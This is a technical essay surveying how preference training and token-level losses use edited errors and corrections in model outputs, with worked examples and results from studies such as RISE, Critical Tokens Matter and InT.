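Suppose the model assigns similar probabilities to 1969 and 1968 as the year of the Moon landing. Let the output vectors be (1, 0.1) for 1969, (1, −0.1) for 1968 and (−1, 0) for 1492, so that the first number separates modern years from older ones and the second separates neighbouring years. If the editor replaces 1969 with 1492, and training widens the gap between those two years by 20 nats, the gap between 1969 and 1968 grows by only 0.1 nats. It would grow by 20 nats if the editor had used 1968 instead. Training also changes the output vectors, which makes the contrast less extreme, but training on an absurd error still mostly strengthens a distinction that the model already makes.

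The other problem is that an edit can correct the answer but leave the mistake that caused it. Suppose pens come in packs of three at £2 a pack, and a user asks what twelve pens cost. The model writes "12 × 2 = 24". The multiplication is correct, but the plan wrongly treats £2 as the price of one pen. If an editor changes only 24 to 8, the right answer, the chosen response now states that 12 × 2 = 8. The wrong plan is in the prefix that both responses share, so it cancels from the loss. A useful edit has to start at the multiplication sign, so that the chosen response begins "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs".

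A planted error can also fail to target the model's mistakes in planning a solution. If an editor takes the correct solution "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs, 4 × 2 = 8" and changes the 8 to 9, the preference pair targets multiplication, which the model had already got right.

### Damaging correct solutions

RISE, a 2024 method by Xu and colleagues, plants errors of this kind. They had Qwen2-7B-Instruct attempt about 9,000 math problems five times each. For each problem with both correct and incorrect attempts, they paired one of each. They then prompted the same model to plant an error in each step of the correct solution by editing about ten tokens. The prompts covered five kinds of error: wrong calculations, wrong substitutions, missing terms, terms in the wrong order and wrong operation signs.

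Xu and colleagues had the model edit its own solutions because they expected it to pick tokens where it is prone to err. That is plausible, but the model inserted these errors on request, into solutions it had got right, which is different from making errors unintentionally.

Each edited pair covers a single step. With $y_{<i}$ for the correct steps before step $i$, the margin is

$$m_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x,y_{<i})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^-\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

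The pair leaves out the later steps, so the shared suffix ends with the damaged step and can do less harm. The full loss adds ordinary DPO on the pairs of whole solutions and a log-likelihood term that guards against likelihood displacement. This term has a weight of 0.05 and applies only when the correct text has become less probable than it was under the reference model.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

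| Training | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| RISE | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |
| Without edited pairs | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Edited pairs only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Without the log-likelihood term | 88.2 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 50.7 |

Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MATH when trained on planted errors alone (58.1) as when trained on its own incorrect attempts alone (58.2). This is the best evidence that planted errors can be good enough. But the two responses in each edited pair also share far more text, so a benefit from small edits could have offset the harm from unrealistic errors.

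Using both kinds of pair added 1.7 points on MATH, where each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The combined run also had more pairs, so a second ordinary pair per problem might have helped as well. The log-likelihood term added 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

Supervised training on the same correct solutions, without any rejected responses, achieved much of the gain. It brought Qwen2-7B to 59.1 on MATH, higher than DPO on either kind of pair alone. But it damaged other abilities. Accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 43.9 to 31.1 per cent after supervised training and rose to 47.5 per cent after RISE.

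Adding more edited pairs per problem lowered Qwen2-7B's accuracy on both tests, probably because the extra pairs mostly concern steps the model already gets right. Qwen2-7B did best with one pair, from a randomly chosen step, while Llama-3.1-8B did best with three. Xu and colleagues point out that Llama's solutions are about three steps longer. Making more attempts at each problem also lowered accuracy, although it brought more problems into training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails the added problems.

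### Which errors went away

To see what RISE had changed, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the first error in each wrong MATH solution. GPT-4o's labels agreed with a manual check in 46 of 50 cases. Before training, about three quarters of Qwen2-7B's errors belonged to the five kinds that RISE introduces by editing, and most of these were wrong calculations. RISE reduced these five kinds more than ordinary DPO did. It also reduced wrong substitutions and missing terms, which ordinary DPO did not.

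The remaining errors, mostly misunderstandings of the problem or of a concept, became more common after both kinds of training. We would expect this from the pens example, since damaging a number in a sound solution cannot teach the model to choose a better plan. Part of the increase may come from counting only the first error in each solution. If training removes a slip that came before a misunderstanding, the misunderstanding becomes the first error.

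Matching the kinds of error more closely to the model's own made little difference. A generic prompt to introduce any error gave 59.7 per cent on MATH, against 59.9 for the five specific prompts. A training set made up mainly of calculation errors, Qwen2-7B's most common kind, gave 59.0.

The benefit was smaller for some other models. Adding edited pairs to ordinary DPO raised MATH accuracy by 0.7 points for Ministral-8B and by 0.06 for Qwen2.5-7B, which had started at 74.4 per cent. Perhaps Qwen2.5-7B, the stronger model, seldom made the planted errors. RISE also didn't change the scores of two models of about 70 billion parameters on AIME, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. Xu and colleagues attribute this to failures that have little to do with small slips.

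### The right errors in the wrong places

Even an exact copy of the model's mistakes may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to notice and repair errors in their own work. They used supervised training, not DPO, on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. In a fifth of the worked solutions, a program inserted one to four errors and followed each with a notice of the mistake and the correct step. The loss covered the notice and the correction but not the error.

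For multiplication, Wu and colleagues designed the planted errors after studying trained models' mistakes. To check the match, they drew 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 real mistakes. For every model, at least 95 per cent of the real mistakes matched a planted error digit for digit.

The models still handled real errors much worse than planted ones. In multiplication, gemma-3-1B detected 83 per cent of planted errors but only 20 per cent of real ones. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B detected 78 per cent of real errors but corrected only 40 per cent, compared with 99 per cent of planted ones. In Sudoku, it detected 94 per cent of planted errors but only 8 per cent of real ones.

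Wu and colleagues do not establish the mechanism, but it may depend on whether the model has a correct number to compare the error with. The program planted errors at random places, where the model could often have worked out the right number. When the model makes a mistake itself, its own calculation has produced the wrong number, so it has no correct one to check against.

DPO trains a model to avoid errors rather than notice them, so the result carries over only by analogy. But the distinction between an error and its context matters for edited pairs too. Suppose a model gives the right number a probability of 0.99 in one step and 0.5 in another. Training on an error planted in the first step can do little to prevent an identical error in the second. Qwen2-7B's single edited pair per problem came from a random step, so in a six-step solution with one error-prone step, it would have missed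 that step five times out of six.

Wu and colleagues also tried prompting language models to write more realistic errors. The outputs often contained implausible errors or announcements that a mistake was being made. RISE's prompts include an instruction against such announcements, but this can't ensure that the errors are plausible.

### Corrections the model would not have written

When an editor corrects the model's own mistake, the rejected span is certainly one the model writes, but the model may give the correction a very low probability. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO can hardly learn from such corrections.

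Yang and colleagues start from the objective behind DPO, which rewards good answers but penalises KL divergence from the reference model. If the reference model gives a response almost zero probability, any policy that produces it with a fixed positive probability has an almost infinite divergence. They conclude that training can never make the model produce such a response.

The probability of a whole response is a poor test of whether a model would write it. A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, but the probability of any particular long answer is tiny. An answer of 100 tokens at 0.5 each has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, even if the model has just written it. For an edited pair, the relevant measure is the probability of the corrected tokens in their context. If the model wrote "two" with a probability of 0.6 and would have written the correct "three" with a probability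 of 0.2, the correction lowers the log-probability at that position by only 1.1 nats.

A weaker version of the argument holds. DPO rewards a relative increase in a token's probability, even if the final probability is low. Suppose training raises the correct token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this adds 0.69 to the margin. Lowering the rejected token's probability can then widen the margin enough to make the loss low, even though the model still hardly ever writes the correct token.

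Yang and colleagues address this problem by making the corrections probable under the model before preference training. They sampled answers from LLaVA-1.5 and had GPT-4V correct the hallucinations with minimal changes. They then fine-tuned the model on the corrected answers and on reference answers for the same pictures. They used the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference model for a modified form of DPO. The table gives the percentage of answers containing a hallucination on AMBER and Object HalBench after training on 4,800 samples.

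| Training | 7B, AMBER | 7B, HalBench | 13B, AMBER | 13B, HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 55.7 | 31.8 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 31.3 |
| Preference training only | 22.6 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 11.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 16.3 |

Fine-tuning followed by preference training worked much better than preference training alone, so the remedy is useful in practice, but the explanation for it is less certain. On AMBER, preference training lowered the 7B model's rate by 12.1 points without fine-tuning and by 11.6 points after it. It removed more points after fine-tuning than without it only in the third column, although its proportional reduction was larger after fine-tuning in three of the four columns. Neither comparison fits the claim that learning from off-policy corrections is nearly impossible. Fine-tuning may help mainly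 because it is effective training on its own.

Yang and colleagues also measured the probabilities of 200 heavily revised answers. These probabilities barely changed after preference training alone but rose clearly when fine-tuning came first. The rise is unsurprising, since fine-tuning trains directly on answers of this kind. The small change without fine-tuning may be due more to weak preference training than to off-policy text. Preference training used one twentieth of the fine-tuning learning rate and changed the 7B model very little, with an average KL divergence per token of 0.039 without fine-tuning and 0.025 after it, compared with 0.276 for fine-tuning itself. Heavily revised answers are also the least similar to minimal edits.

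The final 7B model mentioned 47.9 per cent of the objects in each picture, down from 51.6 per cent before training, so part of its improvement may come from saying less. Fine-tuning alone raised this share to 52.8 per cent and still cut hallucinations by a third.

Yang and colleagues also object to planted errors, because training on them does not directly lower the probability of the hallucinations the model is prone to. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, repeat both objections and compare published methods on LLaVA-1.5. For the 7B model, two methods that plant errors had AMBER rates of 28.7 and 33.3 per cent, against 36.8 without training. RLAIF-V, which takes both answers from the model being trained, reached 15.8, and Nam and Jeong's method reached 9.6. Their method gives the model a list of objects confirmed to be in the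 picture, samples several answers, and has a judge pick a better and a worse one.

This ranking fits the on-policy argument, but the methods also differ in data, judges and training. Xiao and colleagues' HSA-DPO learns from corrections without first fine-tuning on them, yet it cut the 13B model's rate from 28.1 to 12.2 per cent, not far from the 9.4 per cent of Yang and colleagues' method. LLaVA-1.5 wrote those corrections itself after a detector pointed out the errors, so their wording was probably fairly natural to the model. Corrections that contain off-policy information may avoid most of the difficulty if their wording is nearly on-policy.

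### The ideal rejected response

If both planted errors and corrections can miss the model's own distribution, we can ask which distribution the rejected responses ought to have. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive an answer. Suppose the chosen responses are samples from the reference model and the rejected responses are independent samples from another distribution $\pi_l$. If a pair contains the texts $u$ and $v$, the odds that $u$ is the chosen one are

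$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)\,\pi_l(v)\;:\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\pi_l(u).$$

With enough data, DPO reproduces these odds in its margins. For the trained model to equal a target $\pi^*$, the reward $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must therefore equal $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_l)$ up to a constant. Solving for $\pi_l$ gives the ideal distribution:

$$\pi_l\;\propto\;(\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1+\beta}\,(\pi^*)^{-\beta}.$$

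Suppose the reference model gives 1969, 1968 and 1967 probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the target probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. With $\beta$ at 0.1, 63 per cent of the ideal rejected responses contain 1969, 25 per cent contain 1968 and 12 per cent contain 1967. Most give the correct year, 1969, as ordinary samples from the model do, and each error is only slightly more common than in those samples.

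Editors make every chosen response right and every rejected one wrong, but the errors they plant may differ from the model's own. If they always plant the year 1968 and the model's usual mistake is 1967, then 1967 appears in neither response. The loss doesn't directly constrain the probability of 1967, and the gradient on its logit is zero. Planted errors therefore have to cover the mistakes the model makes.

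The proportions also matter when nobody has checked the chosen responses. Suppose the chosen responses are raw samples from the reference model above, and the rejected responses contain 1969 in 60 per cent of cases, 1968 in 10 per cent and 1967 in 30 per cent. The wrong year 1968 is then twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 98 per cent.

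The derivation also assumes that the two responses are independent, which is false for edited pairs. Let $q(v\mid u)$ be the probability that an editor turns $u$ into $v$. The odds become

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)\,q(v\mid u)\;:\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,q(u\mid v).$$

If the editor only turns right answers into wrong ones, one side is zero. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows without limit, so the formula no longer gives a specific target. If the editor makes random changes that are equally likely in both directions, $q$ cancels. DPO's optimum is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1+1/\beta}$, which is the eleventh power of the reference model when $\beta$ is 0.1. This training makes the model far more confident in whatever it already preferred, including its mistakes. Random changes are therefore useful only when someone has checked that the unedited answer is right.

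Won and colleagues also assume that the data cover every possible response and that the designer knows the target $\pi^*$, which training is supposed to find. They acknowledge both limits. They tested the formula on an artificial problem with 32 possible answers and a known target, where DPO came closer to the target than four other losses did. This result supports the algebra but provides little evidence about edited text. They offer the formula as a way to settle the dispute between researchers who want a strong contrast and those who want minimal differences, and they treat neither as a goal in itself.

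### The token where a solution fails

Even a realistic error may not be the point where an answer went wrong. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for that point in 200 failed solutions by Llama-3-8B, half to GSM8K problems and half to MATH problems. They had the model continue 64 times after each token and counted how many continuations reached the right answer. They defined the critical token as the first one after which no continuation succeeded, provided that fewer than 5 per cent succeeded after any later token. They found a critical token in 199 of the 200 solutions. In their leading example, it is "owed", and the model often solves the problem if it writes "paid" instead.

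In 65 per cent of the GSM8K solutions and 87 per cent of the MATH solutions, the critical token differed from the token that human annotators had marked as the error. In MATH, the critical token came before the marked error in 56 solutions and after it in 31.

An editor who repairs only the marked token would therefore change the critical token in about a third of the GSM8K solutions and an eighth of the MATH solutions. When the critical token comes before the marked one, it stays in the shared prefix, as "12 × 2" did in the pens example, and cancels from the loss. When it comes after, the model could still sometimes recover from the marked error, so the edit penalises a mistake that had not yet ruined the solution.

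Planted errors can also miss the critical token because RISE mainly changes numbers, symbols and terms. Only 45 of the 100 critical tokens in GSM8K and 56 in MATH were numbers or operators, and the others were words and punctuation marks. These counts come from one base model, and another model may fail in other places.

To test whether critical tokens matter, Lin and colleagues prevented the model from writing the critical token and had it continue with a different one. About 30 per cent of single attempts then succeeded, and more than 90 per cent of the problems had at least one success in 64 attempts. The baseline is zero by definition, because a token is critical only if every sampled attempt after it failed. *Finding the Cracks* (2026), which identifies critical tokens by a different method, used random tokens as a control. In 100 failed MATH solutions, replacing critical tokens improved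 accuracy much more than replacing random ones.

Finding critical tokens by repeated sampling is expensive: it took an average of 581,425 extra tokens per GSM8K solution. Lin and colleagues therefore estimate them with two helper models, one fine-tuned on correct solutions and one on incorrect ones. If these give a token the probabilities $P^+$ and $P^-$, its score is

$$s_t=\frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{P^+(y_t)^2}{P^-(y_t)},$$

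where $Z$ makes the scores at each position add up to one over the vocabulary. Their method, cDPO, gives each rejected token a weight of $1-s_t$, so a token typical of incorrect solutions keeps nearly its full penalty.

Averaged over Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B and DeepSeek-math-7B, cDPO scored 77.2 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 70.5 for plain DPO and 75.4 for DPO with a log-likelihood term. On a 500-question subset of MATH, the scores were 33.4, 29.4 and 32.3. Adding the log-likelihood term therefore produced most of the gain over plain DPO without locating any critical tokens. The location of the penalty may not explain the remaining one or two points, because cDPO's weights also reduce the total penalty on the rejected response, and Lin and colleagues doubled the learning rate for cDPO.

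cDPO was trained on ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, so it doesn't show what editing the critical token would achieve. Such an edit would replace "owed" with "paid" and let the model write the rest itself, much as online methods intervene at the first failure. The chosen and rejected responses would then diverge where the solution went wrong.

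## Is a rejected span needed once the correction is known?

After an editor finds where an answer goes wrong and corrects it, training can use the result with or without a preference pair. It can lower the probability of the faulty span, which doesn't require a correction, or raise the probability of the corrected span, which doesn't require a record of the error. It can also contrast the two spans, as DPO does.

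### Three losses at the same prefix

Let $s$ be the prompt together with the shared prefix, and let $e^+$ and $e^-$ be the corrected and the faulty span. A common loss for pushing a span down is unlikelihood, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model does not write it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=-\log\left(1-\pi_\theta(e^-\mid s)\right).$$

Raising the correction is ordinary supervised training, restricted to the corrected tokens:

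$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}=-\log\pi_\theta(e^+\mid s).$$

The contrast is DPO on the two spans, where $\rho$ is again the log-probability ratio to the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\rho(e^+\mid s)-\beta\rho(e^-\mid s)\right).$$

None of these losses includes the text after the fault, so none of them can damage a shared suffix directly.

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.7 to the wrong year 1968, 0.2 to the right year 1969, and 0.1 to another wrong year, 1967. The table shows the push on each logit, omitting an overall factor that differs between the losses.

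| Loss | 1969 (right) | 1968 (the model's error) | 1967 (also wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the error | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Raise the correction | +0.8 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Contrast | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The third row is the sum of the first two, so a rejected span is needed only if adding the first row to the second helps.

Lowering the probability of an error does not specify what the model should write instead. Suppose the correct year is 1969, and the model gives 0.2 to 1969, 0.1 to 1967 and the rest to the error, 1968. If the probability of 1968 falls to zero and the other two years keep their proportions, 1969 ends up with a probability of two thirds. But if the model had started with 0.2 on 1967 and 0.1 on 1969, the same training would leave it writing the wrong year two times in three.

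When only one continuation is right, such as the year 1969, raising its probability close to one leaves almost none for any other year. Until the probability is that high, the loss doesn't control how the rest is divided among the wrong years. The loss can also lower the probability of equally good continuations, such as "after four days" when the editor writes "four days later".

The contrast, like any DPO loss, fixes only the ratio of the two probabilities, so 1969 itself may stay unlikely.

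### Penalising marked spans

*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024) adapted DPO to use marked spans instead of pairs of responses. The vision-language model InstructBLIP described 4,000 photographs four times each, and ten annotators marked spans in the 16,000 descriptions as accurate, inaccurate, analytical or unsure. Analytical spans were subjective comments, such as a remark that a street looks lively.

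Their fine-grained DPO compares each span $e$ only with its own probability under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\pm\beta\rho(e\mid s)\right),$$

with a plus sign for accurate spans and a minus sign for inaccurate ones. Here $s$ includes everything the model wrote before the span. The method is thus not purely a penalty, since it also raises the accurate spans. But at the place where the model went wrong, it never shows the right words. If the model invents "a man at the corner", the loss makes that phrase less likely without indicating that there is a bicycle there, or nothing at all.

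Annotators then checked descriptions of 50 new photographs. The share of descriptive words that were accurate rose from 71 to 83 per cent when the model always chose its most likely token. The inaccurate share therefore fell from 29 to 17 per cent, which is the 41 per cent reduction in hallucination reported in the abstract. Picking the best of 64 descriptions with a trained reward model did slightly better, at 87 per cent, but requires writing all 64 each time.

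Penalising a span may not help if the penalty leaves open what the model writes instead. When Gunjal and colleagues also penalised the analytical spans, accuracy was 70 per cent, no better than before training. They suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis. Making that sentence less likely may have led the model to keep describing after it had covered everything it could see. The version without this penalty did better, but its descriptions were slightly more generic, so some of its gain may come from vaguer claims.

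One remedy is to specify where the lost probability should go. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) does this by setting the marked token's probability to zero, rescaling the rest of the original model's distribution to sum to one, and training towards the resulting distribution. Of all distributions that avoid the token, this one is closest to the original in KL divergence.

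They tested the method on T5, a 220-million-parameter model from 2019, which they had trained to reply to online comments. Unlikelihood training on toxic tokens, with ordinary training on the rest, cut the share of toxic replies from 8.2 to 1.7 per cent but put stray double question marks into 5.4 per cent of replies. One version of the new method cut toxicity to 1.0 per cent, left almost no such marks, and kept the replies closer to the original model's. Much of the damage from a penalty therefore comes from not specifying a replacement for the penalised token, and a sensible default repairs it. For a factual error, though, the default is only the model's next guess, so the method trains the model towards 1967 if that is the next guess.

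Penalizing the bad span can still work better than leaving it out of training. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned translation models of 602 million parameters on other systems' translations, in which professional translators had marked the errors. The scores below come from MetricX, an automatic measure on which lower is better.

| Training | English–German | Chinese–English |
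|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| All tokens | 3.57 | 4.25 |
| Marked errors left out | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Marked errors penalised | 3.33 | 4.09 |
| Also without the text after the first error | 2.94 | 4.09 |

The penalty improved both scores, but the second gain is too small to count as a real difference. Dropping the text after the first error helped German more than twice as much as the penalty did. The dropped words may be good translations, but they follow a context that the model should never produce. Replacements were also easier to find under the penalty because the data contained about ten translations of each source text, and another system had often got the passage right.

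### Training only the repaired tokens

The clearest evidence for raising only the correction's probability comes from Yakovleva and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, to follow instructions about its reasoning rather than its answer. The six kinds of instruction were to reason in capitals, in JSON, in a given language, within a word limit, without commas, or with a set disclaimer. The problems came from mathematics and science tests.

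For example, if the model begins in English when it should reason in Chinese, the editor replaces the opening with Chinese and the model continues from there. The editor can intervene up to ten times in one trace, and the researchers discard any trace that still breaks the instruction. Scripts make the simplest edits, and GPT-5 makes the rest.

Each repair contributes a very short training target, starting with the first token the editor changed. If the model would then return to its original text, the target grows one token at a time until the model no longer does so. The loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$, averaged over the repaired tokens of a trace. A second term, with equal weight, penalises KL divergence from the base model on the text the model wrote after each repair.

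The table compares this method with the alternatives. The first three columns give the percentage of responses whose reasoning followed the instruction on the ReasonIF benchmark, on a different set of prompts, and with kinds of instruction that training had not covered. The last column gives accuracy on 400 olympiad-level problems without any reasoning instruction. Results for trained models are averages of three runs.

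| Training | ReasonIF | New prompts | New instructions | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 21 | 2 | 61 |
| Imitating whole edited traces | 40.3 | 57.1 | 5 | 61 |
| Edits of those traces only | 87 | 96.6 | 68.4 | 57 |
| Fresh edits during training | 97 | 95 | 34 | 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Imitating GPT-5's traces | 92 | 96.8 | 63 | 43 |

The second and third rows are strong evidence for localisation because both models were given the same traces with the same repairs. Both trained on the repaired tokens, but the model in the second row also trained on everything around them and learned far less. In most of the earlier comparisons, the data, the editor or the quality gap changed along with the size of the edit.

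Much of the difference arises because imitation averages the loss over all tokens. If ten tokens in a 3,000-token trace are repairs, they get about 0.3% of the weight. The other tokens are the model's own samples, whose gradients nearly cancel out at the start of training, so they contribute mostly noise. Both methods used the same learning rate. A higher one might have helped imitation somewhat, but it would also have amplified the noise.

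This also helps explain why token weights brought only modest gains in preference training. Plain DPO on an edited pair is already partly limited to the edit, because the shared prefix cancels. Ordinary imitation has no such cancellation, so restricting it to the edit changes much more.

Reinforcement learning, which scored whole traces for compliance, did worst on JSON. The base model never complied in this category of the benchmark, and it still never did after reinforcement learning. If every attempt fails, every attempt gets the same reward, and the model has nothing to learn from. Training on the edits alone reached 75 per cent compliance, because the editor's corrections could supply the opening bracket that the model never tried.

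The ranking was similar for Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model from another family. Compliance was 8 per cent at the start, 50 per cent after imitating whole edited traces, 79 per cent after training on the edits in those traces, 13 per cent after reinforcement learning and 96 per cent with fresh edits.

### The penalty on drift, and other limits

The most obvious difference between the two training runs on the same text is that imitation had no separate KL penalty, although training on the model's own samples also keeps it near its starting point. Yakovleva and colleagues therefore repeated the training on edits without the penalty. Compliance on ReasonIF fell only from 87 to 85 per cent, so the penalty explains almost none of the 47-point gap.

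Holding the rest of the model's reasoning in place during training matters much more for transfer than for the six trained behaviours, which the model learned from locating the edits. Without it, compliance with new kinds of instruction fell from 68.4 to 30 per cent and varied widely between runs. Those instructions asked the model to draft an answer between tags, use labelled sections, or compare two approaches.

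Fresh edits gave the best result on ReasonIF but only half the transfer of a fixed set (34 per cent against 68.4). Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that once the model has stopped making its most common mistakes, new edits mostly cover what remains of the same six categories, while a fixed set keeps the full range of early failures. If so, mixing old and new edits might keep both advantages, but they did not test this.

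Training on a few tokens doesn't ensure that only a few behaviours change. Accuracy on olympiad problems fell by four points after training on the fixed edits and by two points with fresh edits. Imitating GPT-5 lowered accuracy by a much larger 18 points, but imitating the model's own edited traces did not lower it.

The tasks also suit this loss unusually well. A program or a language model can check whether reasoning contains a comma, and the right repair is usually obvious. Few faults in ordinary answers are so easy to check and repair. In a further experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues taught the model to draft a reply, review it against the user's requirements and revise it if necessary. The editor corrected both the content and the format of the reviews. The model followed the procedure in 92 per cent of responses. When a prompt had one requirement, of a kind seen in training, the model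 met it 96 per cent of the time, up from 85. On other kinds of requirement it did slightly worse than before, though the difference is within chance. It flagged and revised only 18 per cent of 631 faulty drafts. Local edits can apparently teach a model to carry out a review more easily than to notice faults.

### Replacing a whole step

*InT* (intervention training; Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to competition mathematics, where a correction has to supply an idea. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, receives its own failed solution and a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes one step to replace it. It can do this for problems it cannot solve, because comparing two solutions is easier than producing one. Most replacements are under 200 tokens long, which is far longer than a two-token repair but still a small part of solutions that average nearly 7,000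 tokens.

Before any training, they tested the replacements on 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. They had the model continue 32 times from different points in a failed solution.

| Starting point | Correct continuations | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| After the wrong step | 0.07% | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.07% | 31 |
| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
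| After a replacement written with it | 1.56% | 80 |

In the second row, the wrong step was removed and the model tried again, which is close to what a well-placed penalty would achieve. This made almost no difference because the model had no good alternative to the error. The test was harsh, though, because it used problems the model had always failed. On easier problems, Lin and colleagues often turned a failed solution into a correct one just by blocking its critical token. A penalty can therefore be enough when the model already gives a correct continuation a reasonable probability, but on harder problems something has to supply the missing step.

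Unlike edit-based training, InT computes its loss on the correct steps before the error as well as on the replacement. It leaves out the continuation. In an ablation on 235 problems, a model trained this way solved 202 at least once, compared with 162 when trained on the replacement alone and 111 when the continuation was included.

The harm from the continuation agrees with the results on Qwen3-32B, but the benefit from the prefix seems to contradict them. This difference may be due to the kind of correction. An instruction to avoid commas applies after almost any text, whereas a replacement step in a proof makes sense only after the steps that led to it. Yang and colleagues argue that without training on the prefix, the model may start its solution differently and never reach the place where the correction applies. The KL penalty in edit-based training may also help prevent this by keeping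 the model close to its original reasoning.

After this fine-tuning, the model went through ordinary reinforcement learning. The headline gain on IMO-AnswerBench, from 11.7 to 25.6 per cent, combines both stages. Reinforcement learning alone reached 23.5 per cent, so fine-tuning on replacements added 2.1 points, less than one problem on a test of 40 selected problems. InT has a larger lead in the paper's overall average, 33.7 against 28.3, but that average includes the score on the training problems. Over the four test sets alone, the averages are 34.9 and 32.0.

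A comparison with longer corrections supports keeping them short. When the same model rewrote its whole solution using the reference and then went through the same reinforcement learning, it averaged 28.7 on the four tests, less than with reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions themselves gave 21.2. The InT text was also the most probable under the original model, because that model had written most of it, so the benefit may come from staying on-policy as much as from finding the error.

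### Adding the rejected span back

InT's fine-tuning stage never penalises the wrong step directly, and edit-based training never penalises the original tokens. Yakovleva and colleagues' results show that a correction alone can produce large gains, but they did not run their DPO version, so their results do not show what the rejected span would have added.

The closest direct test is an older, smaller study, *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023). It used medical notes that a model had written from doctor-patient conversations. Doctors and scribes corrected the notes in their normal work, changing about 6 per cent of the tokens. The researchers trained T5 models on 1,279 of these edits in three ways. The first used likelihood on the corrected note. The second used only the original note, with unlikelihood on the words the editor had removed and likelihood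 on those kept. The third combined the two.

On ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the corrected note, likelihood alone scored 57.8, the penalty version 57.6 and the combination 58.4. On a measure of whether the right medical terms appeared, the scores were 61.0, 61.1 and 62.1. Compared with likelihood alone, the combination repeated about 5 per cent fewer of the words that editors had deleted, but also produced about 7 per cent fewer of the words they had added. Using the rejected words as well as the correction therefore seems to have helped a little, though some of the gain may have come from training on the kept words twice, which the combination also did.

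Yao and colleagues then compared these losses with DPO on GPT-2 (117 million parameters). ROUGE-1 was 38.1 for likelihood alone, 39.4 for the combination, and 37.9 or 37.2 for DPO, depending on $\beta$. They attribute DPO's lower scores to its penalising the whole rejected note when most of its words were fine. The prefix shared by the two notes cancels in DPO's loss, so this explanation can apply only to the text after the first edit. Unlike the combination, DPO also has no term that keeps the corrected note probable.

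A DPO version of edit-based training would avoid the first of these problems, because it would compare only the two short spans. For many edits, it would also be almost identical at first to training on the correction, because when a model is confident in its mistake, raising the probability of any other token already lowers that of the mistake. Suppose the model should write in capitals but gives "the" a probability of 0.95 and "THE" a probability of 0.001. Training on the correction pushes the logit of "the" by −0.95 and that of "THE" by +0.999, while the contrast pushes them by −1 and +1.

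The two losses differ most when the mistake is already unlikely. If the right token has a probability of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.04, raising the correction pushes them by only +0.05 and −0.04, while the contrast pushes them by +1 and −1. This could matter in long reasoning, where small risks add up. If a model has 300 opportunities to write a forbidden comma and a 1 per cent chance of writing one each time, it will finish the trace without a comma only about 5 per cent of the time. However, fresh edits raised comma compliance to 99 per cent without any rejected tokens, so repeated correction can also remove rare slips.

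Researchers could measure what the rejected span adds by training on the same edited traces with DPO and with a likelihood loss, using the same KL penalty for both. They would need to tune the learning rate separately for each loss, because at the usual values of $\beta$ the DPO gradient is initially scaled by a much smaller factor than the likelihood gradient. A third run with both terms would show whether the contrast helps only when another term keeps the corrected span probable.
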